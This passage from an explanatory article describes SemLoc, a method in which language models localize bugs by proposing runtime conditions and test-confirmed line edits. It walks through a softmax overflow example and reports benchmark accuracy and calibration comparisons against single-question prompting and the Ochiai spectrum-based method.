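Adding the same amount to every number doesn't change the probabilities, so the faulty version works for small inputs. For numbers around 1,000, the exponentials are too large for the computer to represent, and the result is "not a number". Two tests with small numbers pass and two with large numbers fail, but all four run the same lines, so Ochiai gives every line the same score.

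SemLoc gives the model the function, the tests and the error messages. The model returns up to five suspicious lines, along with conditions that should hold at particular points in the program. Here, one condition is that no shifted value is positive, and another is that every result lies between 0 and 1. SemLoc inserts these conditions into the code and runs the tests to see which conditions fail.

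Counting failures would favour the condition on the results, because it fails in exactly the two failing tests, but that condition only describes the symptom. The condition on the shifted values points to the cause, but it fails in all four tests because the faulty line also runs when the answer is correct.

To determine which suspicious line is at fault, SemLoc has the model rewrite one line at a time and runs the tests again after each change. Rewriting the return line doesn't fix the failures, but changing `x + m` to `x - m` makes all four tests pass, so SemLoc marks that line as confirmed.

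| Average over four models, 809 bugs | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SemLoc | 81.4% | 93.4% |
| Same inputs, one question | 82.0% | 96.0% |
| Function only | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| Spectrum-based (Ochiai) | 15.7% | 62.7% |

All this work didn't make the first suggestion more accurate than that of a model that received the same inputs and answered a single question. The single-question model was slightly better when the first five suggestions were counted. The large gain came from showing the model the tests and error messages, as it did with GPT-4 on the Java bugs.

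SemLoc's advantage is that it shows which suggestions to trust. The tests confirmed 68.4% of its first suggestions, and 93.6% of those were right. The totals imply that only about 55% of the unconfirmed suggestions were right. A programmer could accept the confirmed ones fairly safely and focus on checking the remaining third, which contains three quarters of the mistakes.

The models' own confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right than running the code with SemLoc. When they answered the single question, they rated their confidence at 0.9 or higher for 76% of their answers, and 84% of those were right. Raising the threshold enough to match SemLoc's precision would have left fewer than 10% of the answers. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, was an exception, because 95.6% of its confident answers were right, compared with 94.7% of those that SemLoc confirmed. Filtering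 by confidence also caught more of its mistakes than SemLoc did.

SemLoc works even though many of the conditions are wrong. Of the conditions violated in failing tests, 52% were also violated by the corrected program, so they didn't describe what the code should do. In one function, the fault was a division that should have rounded down. The model's condition required the result to differ from that of the faulty formula, but the correct result is the same for every even number. The condition still led the model to the right line and a working repair.

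The method uses only two to three times as many tokens as a single question, plus about three seconds to run the tests. But its confirmations are only as reliable as those tests. More than half of the wrong lines that passed SemLoc's final check were right next to the fault, where a different edit could also make the tests pass. An AI agent wrote about 20 tests for each function from the corrected code, which a programmer looking for an unknown bug wouldn't have.
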